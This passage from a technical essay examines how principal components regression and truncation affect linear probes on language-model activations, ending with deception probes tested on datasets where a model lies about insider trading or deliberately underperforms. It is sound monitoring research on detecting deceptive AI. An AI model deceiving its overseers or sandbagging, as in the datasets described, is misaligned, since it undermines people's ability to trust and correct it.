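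Simulations by Boot and Keijsers support this view only when the noise is independent. They generated data with two factors and up to 500 predictors and 500 observations. With independent noise, PCR had the lowest error at every factor strength and sample size, and its lead widened as the loadings weakened. When they gave the noise a serial correlation of 0.7, PCR became clearly worse with weak loadings and small samples, while ridge hardly changed. They explain that serial correlation raises the largest noise eigenvalue, so a noise direction can rank second and push a real factor into third place. PCR with k = 2 then discards that factor, while ridge keeps most of it. Choosing k with hindsight recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the best k was much larger than two. Even then, ridge remained more accurate in the smallest samples with weak factors.

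Economic data look more like the second simulation. Boot and Keijsers forecast 127 monthly American series and found ridge and random projections more accurate than PCR for most of them, at every estimation window length. PCR won for about 10% of the series when the window held slightly more months than predictors, and for close to 40% when it held a third as many months as predictors. Its relative performance therefore improved as n/p fell, as the theory predicts. Probes trained on 1,024 examples of width 3,584 have an n/p of 0.29, which is roughly where PCR did best in these data, although it still lost more often than it won.

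Brownlees and colleagues drop the assumption that the outcome depends only on the retained factors. They bound the amount by which PCR's squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor. In simplified form the bound is

$$2\sum_{j>k} \lambda_j (v_j^\top \beta)^2 + C\,\big(1 + p^{1-2a}\big)\,\frac{k \log n}{n}$$

when p is not large compared with n. The sum is the omission error. The rest is estimation error, and for a of at least 1/2 it is within a logarithmic factor of what one would get from the true components. Below 1/2 the factor p^(1−2a) starts to hurt. At p = 4,096 and a = 0.25 it is 64.

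Their theorem also allows k to grow, provided that k·p^(1−a) grows more slowly than n. This matters for activations because nobody knows the number of factors, and a researcher may keep hundreds of components. With p^(1−a) = 512, keeping 100 components makes this product 51,200, and keeping 500 makes it 256,000. Adding measurements can therefore do harm if they do not add signal in proportion. Brownlees and colleagues cite Boivin and Ng, who found empirically that larger sets of economic predictors did not always improve forecasts. Stacking the activations of several layers into one long vector might similarly harm the recovery of a feature that is visible in only one layer.

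### When forecasts settle on the wrong value

Suppose that a factor drives only m of the p predictors, and that p/(mn) tends to a positive number B instead of to zero. Giglio, Xiu and Zhang, in *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, show that PCR is then inconsistent even if the number of factors is known to be one. With independent noise of constant variance, the forecast converges to

$$\frac{1}{1+B}$$

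times the correct value. In the notation of the spiked model B is γ/θ, so this is the shrinkage that Zhao attributes to the noise floor. In the example with θ = 8, PCR forecasts would have half of their proper size at n = 512, two thirds at 1,024 and 91% at 5,120. An economist who wants next quarter's inflation rate cannot live with that, although it would not affect the AUROC of a probe on one component.

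If the noise varies in size between observations or is serially correlated, the estimated factor is a blend of the true factor and the pattern in the noise. This is worse than shrinkage because it also changes the order of the scores.

Partial least squares (PLS) weights each predictor by its covariance with the outcome, but Giglio and colleagues prove that its forecast shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1+B). Each of the p sample covariances contains a chance error of order 1/√n. The squares of these errors sum to about p/n, the squares of the real covariances sum to about m, and the ratio of the two sums is B. PLS can also fit noise as if it were signal. In a simulation with no factor and similar n and p, a one-component PLS forecast stays away from the correct value of zero, while the PCR forecast shrinks towards it.

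The equivalence of PCR and PLS depends on the factor growing in strength. For a spike of fixed strength, the PLS direction has a squared overlap of 1/(1 + γ/θ) with the true direction. The PCA formula has the same denominator, but its numerator is 1 − γ/θ², which produces the detection threshold. For strong spikes this numerator is close to 1 and the methods are equivalent. For a rare feature with θ far below 1, the methods differ, and labels help much more than the econometric result suggests.

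### Selecting predictors with the help of the outcome

Giglio and colleagues repair PCR with supervised PCA, which applies PCA only to predictors that seem to matter for the outcome.

1. Compute the covariance of every predictor with the outcome, and select a fixed number of predictors with the largest covariances in absolute value.
2. Extract the first principal component of the selected predictors.
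3. Regress the outcome and all predictors, including the unselected ones, on this component, and keep the residuals.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the residuals until few of the covariances are distinguishable from zero.
5. Forecast the outcome from the components found.

Earlier versions selected predictors once and then extracted all components together. Giglio and colleagues give two examples in which this fails. In one, a strong factor drives every predictor, a weak factor drives a few of them, and the outcome depends on both. All predictors correlate with the outcome through the strong factor, so selection removes nothing and PCA still misses the weak factor. Once step 3 has removed the strong factor, only the few predictors that the weak factor drives still correlate with the outcome.

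In the other example, half of the predictors depend on the sum of two factors and the other half on the second factor alone, while the outcome depends only on the first factor. The second half of the predictors is uncorrelated with the outcome, so a single selection discards it, even though it is needed to separate the two factors in the sum. After step 3, the residuals of the second half do correlate with those of the outcome, so the next round selects these predictors.

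In theory, supervised PCA has much weaker requirements than PCR. It needs m and n to be large only compared with log(pn), whereas PCR needs n to be large compared with p/m. Supervised PCA may miss factors unrelated to the outcome, but this doesn't harm the forecast. It still fails for factors with a = 0. It also needs a subset of predictors in which the factors are strong, and that could be a serious obstacle for activations.

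Suppose a feature shifts all 4,096 coordinates by similar small amounts. If a researcher keeps a tenth of the coordinates, the feature's spike strength θ and γ both fall to a tenth of their original values. The ratio γ/θ is unchanged, but γ/θ² is ten times larger, so the smaller set is no better for recovering the direction and worse for detecting it. Selecting coordinates helps only if the feature is concentrated in few of them, or if the researcher first re-expresses the activations in a basis where it is.

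Selecting coordinates by their difference in means is unreliable when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature's total shift of three noise standard deviations is spread evenly over 64 coordinates, so that each moves by 0.375 standard deviations. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,024 labelled examples include about ten positives, and the difference in means has a chance error of about 0.31 in every coordinate. More than 900 of the 4,032 irrelevant coordinates would then show a difference larger than 0.375. With balanced labels, the chance error would be 0.06 and practically no irrelevant coordinates would exceed 0.375.

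*Targeted Principal Components Regression* (Ekvall, 2020) fits the covariance of the predictors and the regression together by maximising a joint Gaussian likelihood. In the model, the predictors have uniform noise plus extra variance along k directions, and the regression weights must lie in the span of those directions. The fit therefore favours directions that explain the outcome, whereas ordinary PCR chooses directions from the predictors alone. Under standard conditions, with the number of predictors p fixed and the sample size n growing, the estimated weights are asymptotically as accurate as if the true components were known. In simulations, the method was substantially more accurate than ordinary PCR.

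This view requires more labelled data than most probes have. Ekvall proves consistency only when p/n tends to zero, where n is the number of labelled examples. The model also assumes that the whole signal lies in the leading population components. Targeted PCR can therefore reduce estimation error, but it cannot correct omission error when the relevant direction has little variance.

### Strength depends on the measurements

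Giglio, Xiu and Zhang (2021), in *Test Assets and Weak Factors*, study the return that investors earn for bearing particular risks, and argue that whether a factor is weak depends on the assets used to estimate it. A momentum factor, which captures the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, is strong in portfolios sorted by past returns but may be weak in portfolios sorted by company size, where the exposures to it cancel out. Adding hundreds of portfolios does not help if few of them respond to momentum. Within this framework, they show that PCA, PLS and ridge all give biased estimates when B is positive, and that the ridge penalty adds its own shrinkage.

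For a probe, the coordinates correspond to the portfolios, so a feature's strength would depend on the layer, the token position and any rescaling. A feature that is weak at layer 15 may be strong at layer 20, so it makes little sense to call deception a weak feature of a model without specifying where it was measured.

Most of these theorems hold the factor's variance fixed and weaken only the loadings, but a rare feature with prevalence π can have large loadings and still be weak because its variance, π(1 − π), is small. Bai and Ng note that their framework can be adapted to factors that are weak in this sense, since the results depend on how fast the eigenvalues grow. But a fixed π enters only as a constant, which doesn't affect the growth rate but does affect the factor's strength in a model of finite width. Lowering the prevalence from 50% to 1% reduces that strength 25-fold. If θ grows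 like p^0.25, making up the loss through width alone would take a model about 400,000 times as wide. Rebalancing the data used to compute the components is a far easier way to raise θ.

### One model, one width

A single model has no growth exponent, and setting p^a equal to the observed θ is not a reliable way to assign one. For the 1% feature with θ = 0.089, this gives a = −0.29, which is outside the range of every theorem, and a different constant in the growth law would give a different a. A researcher could measure a by comparing models of different widths that were trained alike. If doubling the width doubles θ for the same feature on the same text, a is 1. If θ stays the same, a is 0 and the threshold results apply.

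A condition without an exponent avoids this difficulty. Fan, Yan and Zheng (2024), in *When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?*, prove error bounds for finite n and p when the noise is independent between observations. With uniform noise, their condition on the weakest factor amounts to

$$\theta \ge C \, \max\!\Big(\frac{p}{n},\, 1\Big) \log \max(p, n)$$

for some sufficiently large constant C that they do not specify. At a width of 4,096 and with 2 million activations, the right side is 14.5 times C. The 1% feature, at 0.089, fails by a wide margin and would fail at any n, although the overlap formula gives its direction a squared overlap of 0.73 with that much data. The discrepancy arises because Fan and colleagues also want accurate factor values for individual observations, which is impossible if the noise in each one swamps the factor. The condition is sufficient and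 not necessary for learning a direction, so failing it does not rule out a useful probe.

The data also cannot rule out a missing weak factor. Zhu (2019), in *How well can we learn large factor models without assuming strong factors?*, studies confidence intervals for one entry of the signal part of a data matrix. An interval that is valid for factors of any strength must stay wide even when all the factors are strong. If the number of factors is instead chosen from the data, and the interval becomes narrow when they are strong, then in the worst case it covers the truth at most half of the time. Zhu concludes that researchers have to assume the factors are strong without being able to confirm it from the data. The theorem is about signal values, not probes, but it is a reason not to conclude from the eigenvalues of a set of activations that the top k components contain everything of interest.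 Checking a probe for a rare behaviour requires held-out examples of that behaviour.

Probe builders have an advantage over economists because they can compute the components from unlabelled text, so n for that step can be far larger than the number of labels. Economists use the same n observations to compute the components and fit the regression, and they cannot get more historical data. With p^(1−a) = 512 and 2 million activations, p^(1−a)/n is below 0.0003, so estimation error from the components would be negligible for a feature that really has a spike strength of 8. The overlap formula supports this inference, but the forecast theorems do not cover separate samples for the two steps.

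The more serious problem is that Stock and Watson, Boot and Keijsers, and Ekvall all assume the outcome depends only on factors among the retained components. This is plausible in macroeconomics, where a few broad movements drive much of the data and also the series that people want to forecast. Language models represent many things at once, and a rare behaviour may rank behind hundreds of directions for topic, syntax and style. It would then be left in the omission term of Brownlees and colleagues' bound.

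## The view that variance is the wrong rule for choosing components

PCR keeps and discards components by their variance, and statisticians have argued about that rule for decades. In 1957, Harold Hotelling warned that even the component with the least variance could be important. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey took the opposite view in a 1977 textbook, writing that components with small variance are unlikely to matter in a regression because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, sided with Hotelling and gave four examples in which components with small variance were important.

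The simplest example is predicting the height of the cloud base, which airports need to do. That height depends on humidity, which can be measured by the gap between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference accounts for only 0.5% of their combined variance. Jolliffe checked this on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, with sea surface temperature as an extra predictor. The last principal component was roughly the difference between the air temperature and the dew point. It held 0.4% of the total variance and was easily the most important predictor of cloud height.

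His other examples came from published work. In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, the eighth component mattered although it held only 0.06% of the variance. In a study that predicted the onset of the monsoon from ten weather variables, the component with the least variance was the third most important. In an economic example with six predictors, a component with 0.04% of the variance was necessary.

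Jolliffe's complaint was partly historical. Hotelling had meant to replace correlated predictors with uncorrelated components and then judge each component, like any other predictor, by its association with the outcome. By the late 1970s several authors were telling readers to judge components by variance alone. One of them credited the rule to earlier writers, including J. N. R. Jeffers, but Jeffers had recommended examining every component.

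Four hand-picked datasets show that the variance rule can fail badly, but not how often it does. Each dataset also had at most ten predictors, so it was easy to test every component against the outcome, which is hard to do with 4,096 components and a handful of positive examples.

A language-model feature could be hidden in the same way as humidity. Suppose a model represents whether a statement is true along one direction and whether it is about to assert the statement along another, with equal strength. If the two agree in 99% of cases, their sum holds 99% of the pair's variance and their difference holds 1%. The difference marks assertions that the model represents as false. PCA would rank the sum near the top and the difference far down.

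### What a probe loses with the discarded components

For a probe, the damage depends on how far apart positives and negatives lie along each component, compared with the spread there. Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_j$, and let $\delta_j$ be the distance between the class means along component j. The best linear probe on the top k components gives component j the weight $\delta_j/\lambda_j$. The average scores of the two classes then differ by

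$$D_k^2 = \sum_{j \le k} \frac{\delta_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

and the variance of the scores within each class is also $D_k^2$. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative therefore has mean $D_k^2$ and variance $2D_k^2$, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D_k}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Call the sum over all p components D². The part of D² that lies beyond component k is the omission error in a form suited to classification.

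Because the variance $\lambda_j$ is in the denominator, a shift of one unit along a component with variance 10 adds 0.1 to D², while the same shift along a component with variance 0.1 adds 10. PCA ranks components by $\lambda_j$ without using $\delta_j$. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that for two Gaussian classes, the components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily contain more of the distance between the classes.

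The table gives the AUROC of the best probe when the top k components hold different shares of D². The first results column is for a feature that a full-width probe detects well, and the second is for one it detects almost perfectly.

| Share of D² in the top k | AUROC if D² = 9 | AUROC if D² = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
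| 1% | 0.58 | 0.64 |

These figures already assume unlimited data, with the components and weights known exactly. AUROC falls slowly at first as separability is lost. Halving D² lowers AUROC by 0.05 if D² starts at 9 and by less than 0.01 if it starts at 25. Truncation can therefore look harmless on easy features even when it discards much of their separability.

There is a small complication. PCA uses the covariance of the whole dataset, which includes the variance that the feature itself creates, whereas the $\lambda_j$ above describe the spread within each class. If $q_k$ is the same sum calculated with the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole dataset, the exact separability is

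$$D_k^2 = \frac{q_k}{1 - \pi(1-\pi)\,q_k}$$

For a feature with D² = 9 and a prevalence of 1%, the sum over all components is 8.3, so the correction hardly matters. At a prevalence of 50%, the sum would be 2.8, and a researcher who skipped the correction would badly underestimate the probe's performance.

### A reason to expect signal in the leading components

Mosteller and Tukey's optimism has some theoretical support. Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, offered a probabilistic explanation for why outcomes often correlate with the leading components. Suppose that the regression weights have no preferred orientation relative to the components. Component j contributes a variance of $\lambda_j \beta_j^2$ to the prediction, where $\beta_j$ is the weight on it. Since the weights are equally likely to be large on any component, a component with a larger $\lambda_j$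 will usually contribute more. If one component has ten times the variance of another, it has about an 80% chance of being the more predictive of the two. Jones and Artemiou (2018), in *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors*, extended the result to predictors that are curves or functions, again with assumptions on the regression weights.

Those assumptions matter a lot for probes. In a typical regression the measurements help determine the outcome, so it is natural to treat the weights as arbitrary. With a probe, the feature helps determine the measurements, because the model computes the feature and writes it into the activation as a shift. One could just as well assume that this shift has no preferred orientation. Component j then contributes $\delta_j^2/\lambda_j$, and the odds reverse, so the component with ten times the variance has only about a 20% probability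 of being the more informative of the two.

The two assumptions lead to very different probe performance. Suppose there are 4,096 components whose variances fall in proportion to 1/j, the feature has D² = 9, and the probe uses the top 100 components. If the weights are randomly oriented, those 100 contain on average 58% of D², for an AUROC of 0.95. If the shift is randomly oriented, they contain 0.06%, and the AUROC is 0.52. Keeping a tenth of D² in the second case would take about 1,300 components.

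Neither assumption is likely to be right for a trained model. Training shapes the shift, and later layers have to read the feature through whatever else varies in the same directions, so training might place important features in directions where little else varies. It might also give them a large shift, which would raise their variance and bring them into the leading components. Green and Romanov describe their theory as a middle path between the two camps, since their formulas take the alignment of the signal with the population components as an input. For activations, that alignment has to be measured.

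### Where a rare feature ranks

A feature's prevalence affects which components are in the top k, although it does not appear in $D_k$. Suppose nothing else varies along a feature's direction, so that a full-width probe could detect the feature perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If variances are proportional to 1/j and p = 4,096, component j holds about 1/(8.9j) of the total variance. A direction with 0.1% of the total would rank near 112, and one with 0.01% near 1,120. A probe on the top 100 components would miss both and have an AUROC of 0.5.

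A feature that accounts for only 0.1% of the variance can still be strong when it is present. To create that much variance, a feature present in 1% of examples must shift the activation by about 0.32 times the typical distance between an activation and the mean, which is a very large shift. If the same feature were present in half of the examples, it would account for 2.5% of the variance and rank fourth or fifth. If it were present in only 0.1% of them, it would rank near 1,100.

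The ranks depend on how quickly the variances fall. If they fell in proportion to 1/j², the directions with 0.1% and 0.01% of the variance would rank near 25 and 78, and a probe on 100 components would keep both. Choosing k to reach a target share of the variance can bring back overfitting. Under the slower decline, reaching 90% of the variance takes almost 1,700 components, which would include both directions but exceeds the 1,024 labelled examples in the larger probing sets.

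Most features probably share their direction with other variation, in which case a rare feature has almost no effect on how its component ranks by variance. Suppose that a feature shifts the activation exactly along one component and has D² = 9. At a prevalence of 1% it raises that component's variance by 9%, while at 50% it would more than triple the variance. The rank of a rare but easily detectable feature therefore depends mostly on what else varies along the same direction. If topic or style varies there, the feature may be in the top 100 components. If little else does, PCA drops the feature, even though a small shift would be enough to make it readable.

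### Features computed equally well but represented unequally

The argument so far takes the shift as given, but training determines it. The size of a feature's representation might increase with the feature's importance to the model, which would make variance a reasonable guide. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this in small networks where they controlled what every feature was for.

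In the basic experiment, a network with four hidden layers received a string of random bits and had to answer two yes-or-no questions. The easy question was whether a single bit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The two answers were independent, each was "yes" half the time, and each determined exactly one output. The network learned to answer both perfectly, including on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the 64-unit last hidden layer each answer explained.

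*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of that variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Each feature was present in half of the examples, so the easy one must have shifted the activations about three times as far as the hard one. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, most noticeably while performance on the hard feature was improving.

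The easy feature took up the first two principal components, although one would have been enough, and the hard feature appeared in the third. Each easy feature that Lampinen and colleagues added pushed the hard feature down one place, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth. They suggest that in a realistic model, with hundreds or thousands of features, the easier ones could swamp some that are important but complex.

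They also truncated the activations. With only the top two components, one of the networks still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Dropping the leading components and keeping the rest harmed the easy feature first. In both tests they passed the truncated activations through the network's own output layer, and a new probe fitted to them might have recovered the hard feature from fewer components.

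The network relied on the low-variance direction to answer the hard question. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard feature's direction, they could reverse every answer to that question without changing the answers to the easy one. The shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature, as one would expect if the network places the hard feature's two classes closer together.

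Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed it, though the easy feature still dominated. The rest arose because a network can compute a complicated function in many ways, which spreads the variance over intermediate results. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of the four relevant bits. If deception is a complicated function of the text and context, it might behave like the hard feature, but this is a guess.

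Another experiment varied how common the features were. The network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the training examples and the other in 10%. It again reached perfect accuracy on all four, but the rarer features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning, since the network learns common features earlier because they receive more training updates.

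Some of the difference is arithmetic. The examples used to measure variance had the same prevalences as the training examples, so a feature with the same shift would explain 2.8 times less variance at 10% prevalence than at 50%, even if training had treated the two identically. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of a smaller shift.

Computing the components from text that contains the feature more often compensates for its rarity in the original sample, but it will not enlarge a shift in the activations that is small because the feature was rare in the model's training data. A behaviour that was rare in both sets of text could have low variance for both reasons.

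The experiments with transformers gave broadly similar results. Near the output, simple features explained more variance than complex ones, and features that the model reported earlier explained more than those it reported later. In tasks where the model answered questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun, which had many possible values, explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural. Most safety probes also target properties with only two values.

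The pattern is not universal. In one family of image networks, shape explained the most variance although it was the hardest feature to learn. In simple networks trained with some common optimisers, the hard feature came to explain slightly more variance than the easy one, but only if the researchers used dropout and trained to convergence. All of the networks were small and trained on artificial data, and none was trained to predict ordinary text. The experiments establish that a network can rely completely on a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

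A probe that keeps every component can also favour features with larger representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. In a deception dataset where the deceptive answers also differ in tone, a full-width probe could similarly favour tone if tone has the larger representation.

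One alternative would be to disregard variance, for example by rescaling every component to the same variance before fitting. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) caution that this would introduce another large bias. In the two-question network, only two of the 64 dimensions in the last hidden layer can affect the output, so equal treatment would give most of the weight to dimensions that are irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Keeping components according to their association with the outcome, as Hotelling had in mind, avoids both biases but needs labels.

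### Measurements in language models

Three studies from 2026 examined where useful information lies in the spectrum of real language models. They support the general claim that variance is a poor guide, but none measured $\delta_j^2/\lambda_j$ for a rare behaviour.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) compared the directions of 27 concepts with the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix in 17 models. Each concept was defined by pairs of words, such as male and female, country and capital, or a verb and its past tense. To find a concept's direction, they ran each word through a model by itself and averaged the differences between the activations of the paired words.

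Acharya and colleagues took the covariance of the unembedding matrix rather than of the activations. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary and turns the last activation into a score for each token. They ordered the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and, for each concept direction, added eigenvectors until they captured half of its squared length. On average, those eigenvectors held 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random directions. Concept directions therefore tended to lie in the low-variance tail.

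The tendency varied between models. In Llama-3.2-3B the figure was 77% for both concepts and random directions. In OLMoE it was 62% for concepts and 74% for random directions, so the concepts in that model tended towards high variance. Acharya and colleagues still count both models as examples of their effect, because a second measure, which compares cumulative squared length with cumulative variance, was negative in all 17 models. However, random directions score below zero on this measure too, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models, so the sign alone is weak evidence. The comparison with random directions clearly supports their claim in 14 of the 17 models.

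Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever the words have in common, which could by itself remove high-variance directions. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with linear probes and with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time. Both methods produced negative scores, but the score for the probes on Qwen2.5-3B was only slightly more negative than the score for random directions (−0.185 against −0.175).

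Another of their experiments is closer to PCR. They projected the activations of 6,585 tokens onto either the top tenth or the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors and trained classifiers to predict each token's part of speech. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 55% with the top tenth and 51% with the bottom tenth. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 64% and 63%, and in two Qwen 2.5 models the bottom tenth did slightly better. Classifiers trained on the full activations reached 78% to 86%, so neither tenth was sufficient. Variance in the unembedding matrix was thus a poor guide to which directions were useful.

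The main gap for activation-PCA probes is that the covariance was computed from the unembedding matrix rather than from activations. A direction can vary little across the rows of that matrix and a great deal across activations, so one cannot infer from these results how much of D² the top 100 components of the activations would keep. The concepts were also properties of single words, and Acharya and colleagues leave open whether honesty or planning would follow the same pattern. Prevalence was not part of the design, and they removed the rare tags for the part-of-speech test.

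Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, used the covariance of activations in GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a width of 768. After the third block of layers, two directions accounted for 90% of the variance, probably because a few huge activations inflate the top components. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading components, ran the rest of the model, and measured its perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are, and a value of 47 is about as uncertain as a choice among 47 equally likely tokens.

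| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled GPT-2's perplexity, which is strong evidence that the model uses low-variance directions. This is a good reason not to choose k by the share of variance retained, because a probe that keeps 99% of the variance can still discard most of what the model uses in its computation.

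Salfati also compared the top 128 principal components in the middle of Mistral 7B with the 128 directions there that best predict its final layer. The two sets overlapped by 4%. If overlap means the shared squared length, this is close to chance, since two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%. The result fits the view that variance carries almost no information about which directions are predictive, and it gives no reason to look for them specifically among the low-variance components.

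His theoretical explanation is less convincing than the perplexity figures. He defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it, finds that sensitivity is about the same in all directions, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform and variance is concentrated in a few directions, importance must be concentrated in those directions too. Average sensitivity may be too coarse a measure if each direction matters a great deal for a few tokens and very little for the rest.

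Perplexity has the same weakness with rare behaviours, because it averages over all tokens. If a model lies in one response out of a thousand, a truncation that removed all information about lying might barely change its perplexity. A high perplexity also does not mean that a given feature has been lost. Salfati did not retrain the later blocks of GPT-2, which had learned to work with complete activations, whereas a researcher fits a probe directly to the truncated activations. Probes for common features often lose little accuracy at values of k that would severely degrade the model's own predictions.

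*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured the angle between each prompt's prediction direction and the main axes of variance across prompts. The prediction direction is the row of the unembedding matrix for the token that the model is about to produce. In ten instruction-tuned models, the average angle was 84 degrees for questions with one-token answers, 87 degrees for the openings of stories, and 86 degrees for a mixture of languages, code and mathematics. At the final layer, the angles fell to between 73 and 82 degrees.

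The near-right angles are what one would expect by chance in spaces this wide. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any one axis and about 87 degrees with the space that ten axes span. Guda interprets the measured angles as a way for the model to keep the next token legible amid a lot of other variation, but they are no larger than chance would produce, so they don't show that models steer predictions away from high variance. With angles this large, a researcher who looked only along the main axes would still see very little of the direction that decides the next token.

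All but the strongest axes could also contain substantial estimation error, because Guda computed them using between 84 and 224 prompts. For a model of width 4,096, that means at least 18 dimensions per prompt.

His interventions give a more balanced picture than the angles. When he disturbed the high-variance directions remaining after he removed the prediction direction, the model's output changed at once, often to a different kind of answer. Disturbing the next group changed the output several tokens later. The low-variance remainder, which contains most of the dimensions, was also necessary for generating text. The leading components therefore matter to the model's behaviour, which Jolliffe never denied, but the lower-variance components matter too.

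The prediction direction is specific to one token and changes at every step. A behaviour such as deception can extend over a whole response and need not favour any particular word, so its direction could lie much closer to the main axes of variance than the prediction direction does, or further from them. Testing this requires enough examples to estimate the behaviour's shift along each component, but a rare behaviour provides few examples.

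## The view that truncation costs little in practice

People who build probes can accept that low-variance directions sometimes matter and still argue that their own probes work well without them. Researchers can easily test this by fitting one classifier to the top k components and another to the full activation, then comparing them on held-out examples. Those who have done so mostly report small losses from truncation, but the most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on deception that did not include exactly this comparison.

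### Deception probes on 100 components

Yoo and Skapars trained probes on one deception dataset and tested them on three others. In the training set, Roleplaying, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions in simple scenarios that give it an opportunity to lie. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving 172 deceptive and 59 honest. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader who decides whether to admit using inside information (61 deceptive, 194 honest). In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and has to answer a direct question about it (84 deceptive, 38 honest). In Sandbagging, it is told to underperform on some tasks (246 deceptive, 375 honest).

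A full-width probe trained on Roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars computed principal components from the 231 Roleplaying responses, kept the top 100, and trained new probes on each test set using only the scores on those components. In cross-validation, these probes had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

This is good evidence that 100 components can be enough, because the insider-trading and sandbagging responses had no influence on which directions PCA kept. The result is also better than the spiked model would predict from 231 responses with 4,096-dimensional activations. If the noise were uniform, deception would have to shift the activations by about 4.7 noise standard deviations to get a sample component of its own. Either the shift is that large, or many components each hold part of the signal, or the noise is far from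 uniform.

Yoo and Skapars did not train a full-width probe on the test sets, though, so how much truncation lowers performance there is unknown. The loss could be considerable. If the full activations had twice the separability of the top 100 components, then by the separability formula a full-width probe would reach about 0.98 on Report instead of 0.94, and 0.94 on Sandbagging instead of 0.87.

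### Which of the 100 components are useful

The Roleplaying probe did poorly on Sandbagging even though the top 100 components contained enough information to do well. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the probe had learned a direction that does not transfer, and they searched for a smaller set of components that would produce one that does. Starting with no components, they tried adding each of the 100 in turn, fitted a probe on Roleplaying each time, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the test set. They repeated this until no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four fifths of each test set and measured the final AUROC on the remaining fifth.

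The search selected an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those sets. When the researchers instead took the same number of components in order of variance, the probe did as well on Confirm, which was already easy, but much worse on the other two.

Yoo and Skapars also list the 35 components, counting repeats, that the search chose when they ran it on each complete test set. Of these, 3 are among the top ten by variance and 19 rank below 50th. Drawing 35 components at random from the top 100 would put about 3.5 in the top ten and 17.5 below 50th. Within the top 100, a component's variance rank carried essentially no information about whether it would help a probe transfer.

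This result partly supports both sides of the argument over variance. The signal was in the top 100 components, which is consistent with the practical view, but, as Jolliffe would have expected, ranking them by variance did not show which ones carried it. If usefulness does not decline between the 1st component and the 100th, there is little reason to think it stops at the 101st, but nobody has tested the last 130 of the 230 components that the 231 responses define.

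The experiment also shows that discarding components can improve a probe. On Report, keeping about 15 well-chosen components instead of the full activation raised the Roleplaying probe's AUROC by 0.22, because the discarded directions included some that had worsened its predictions. The gain depended on good selection, which in this case required labels from the test set.

Simpler rankings did not work as well. The components that a Roleplaying probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation, and 10 of the first 15 were among the top 12 by variance. Yoo and Skapars also ranked components by their weight in a probe trained on the test set, then refitted a probe on Roleplaying using the highest-ranked ones. This did well on Report but worse than guessing on Sandbagging. One possible reason is that a component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both the training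 and test data, but in opposite directions.

A language model did better without any test labels. For each of the 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the 8 highest-scoring and 8 lowest-scoring Roleplaying examples. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components rated 6 both times, the highest rating any component received. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and another picked up hedged, defensive wording in the style of a press office.

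A Roleplaying probe on those 19 components reached 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap between the full-width probe and the search. On Sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. On both, it beat a probe on the 19 highest-variance components by a wide margin. The judge's ratings were far from perfect, since it gave a 3 to a component that the search had chosen for both Report and Sandbagging, apparently because the component was mostly about medical leave and project updates. The judge also knew that it was looking for deception, and it could rate only the components that PCA had kept.

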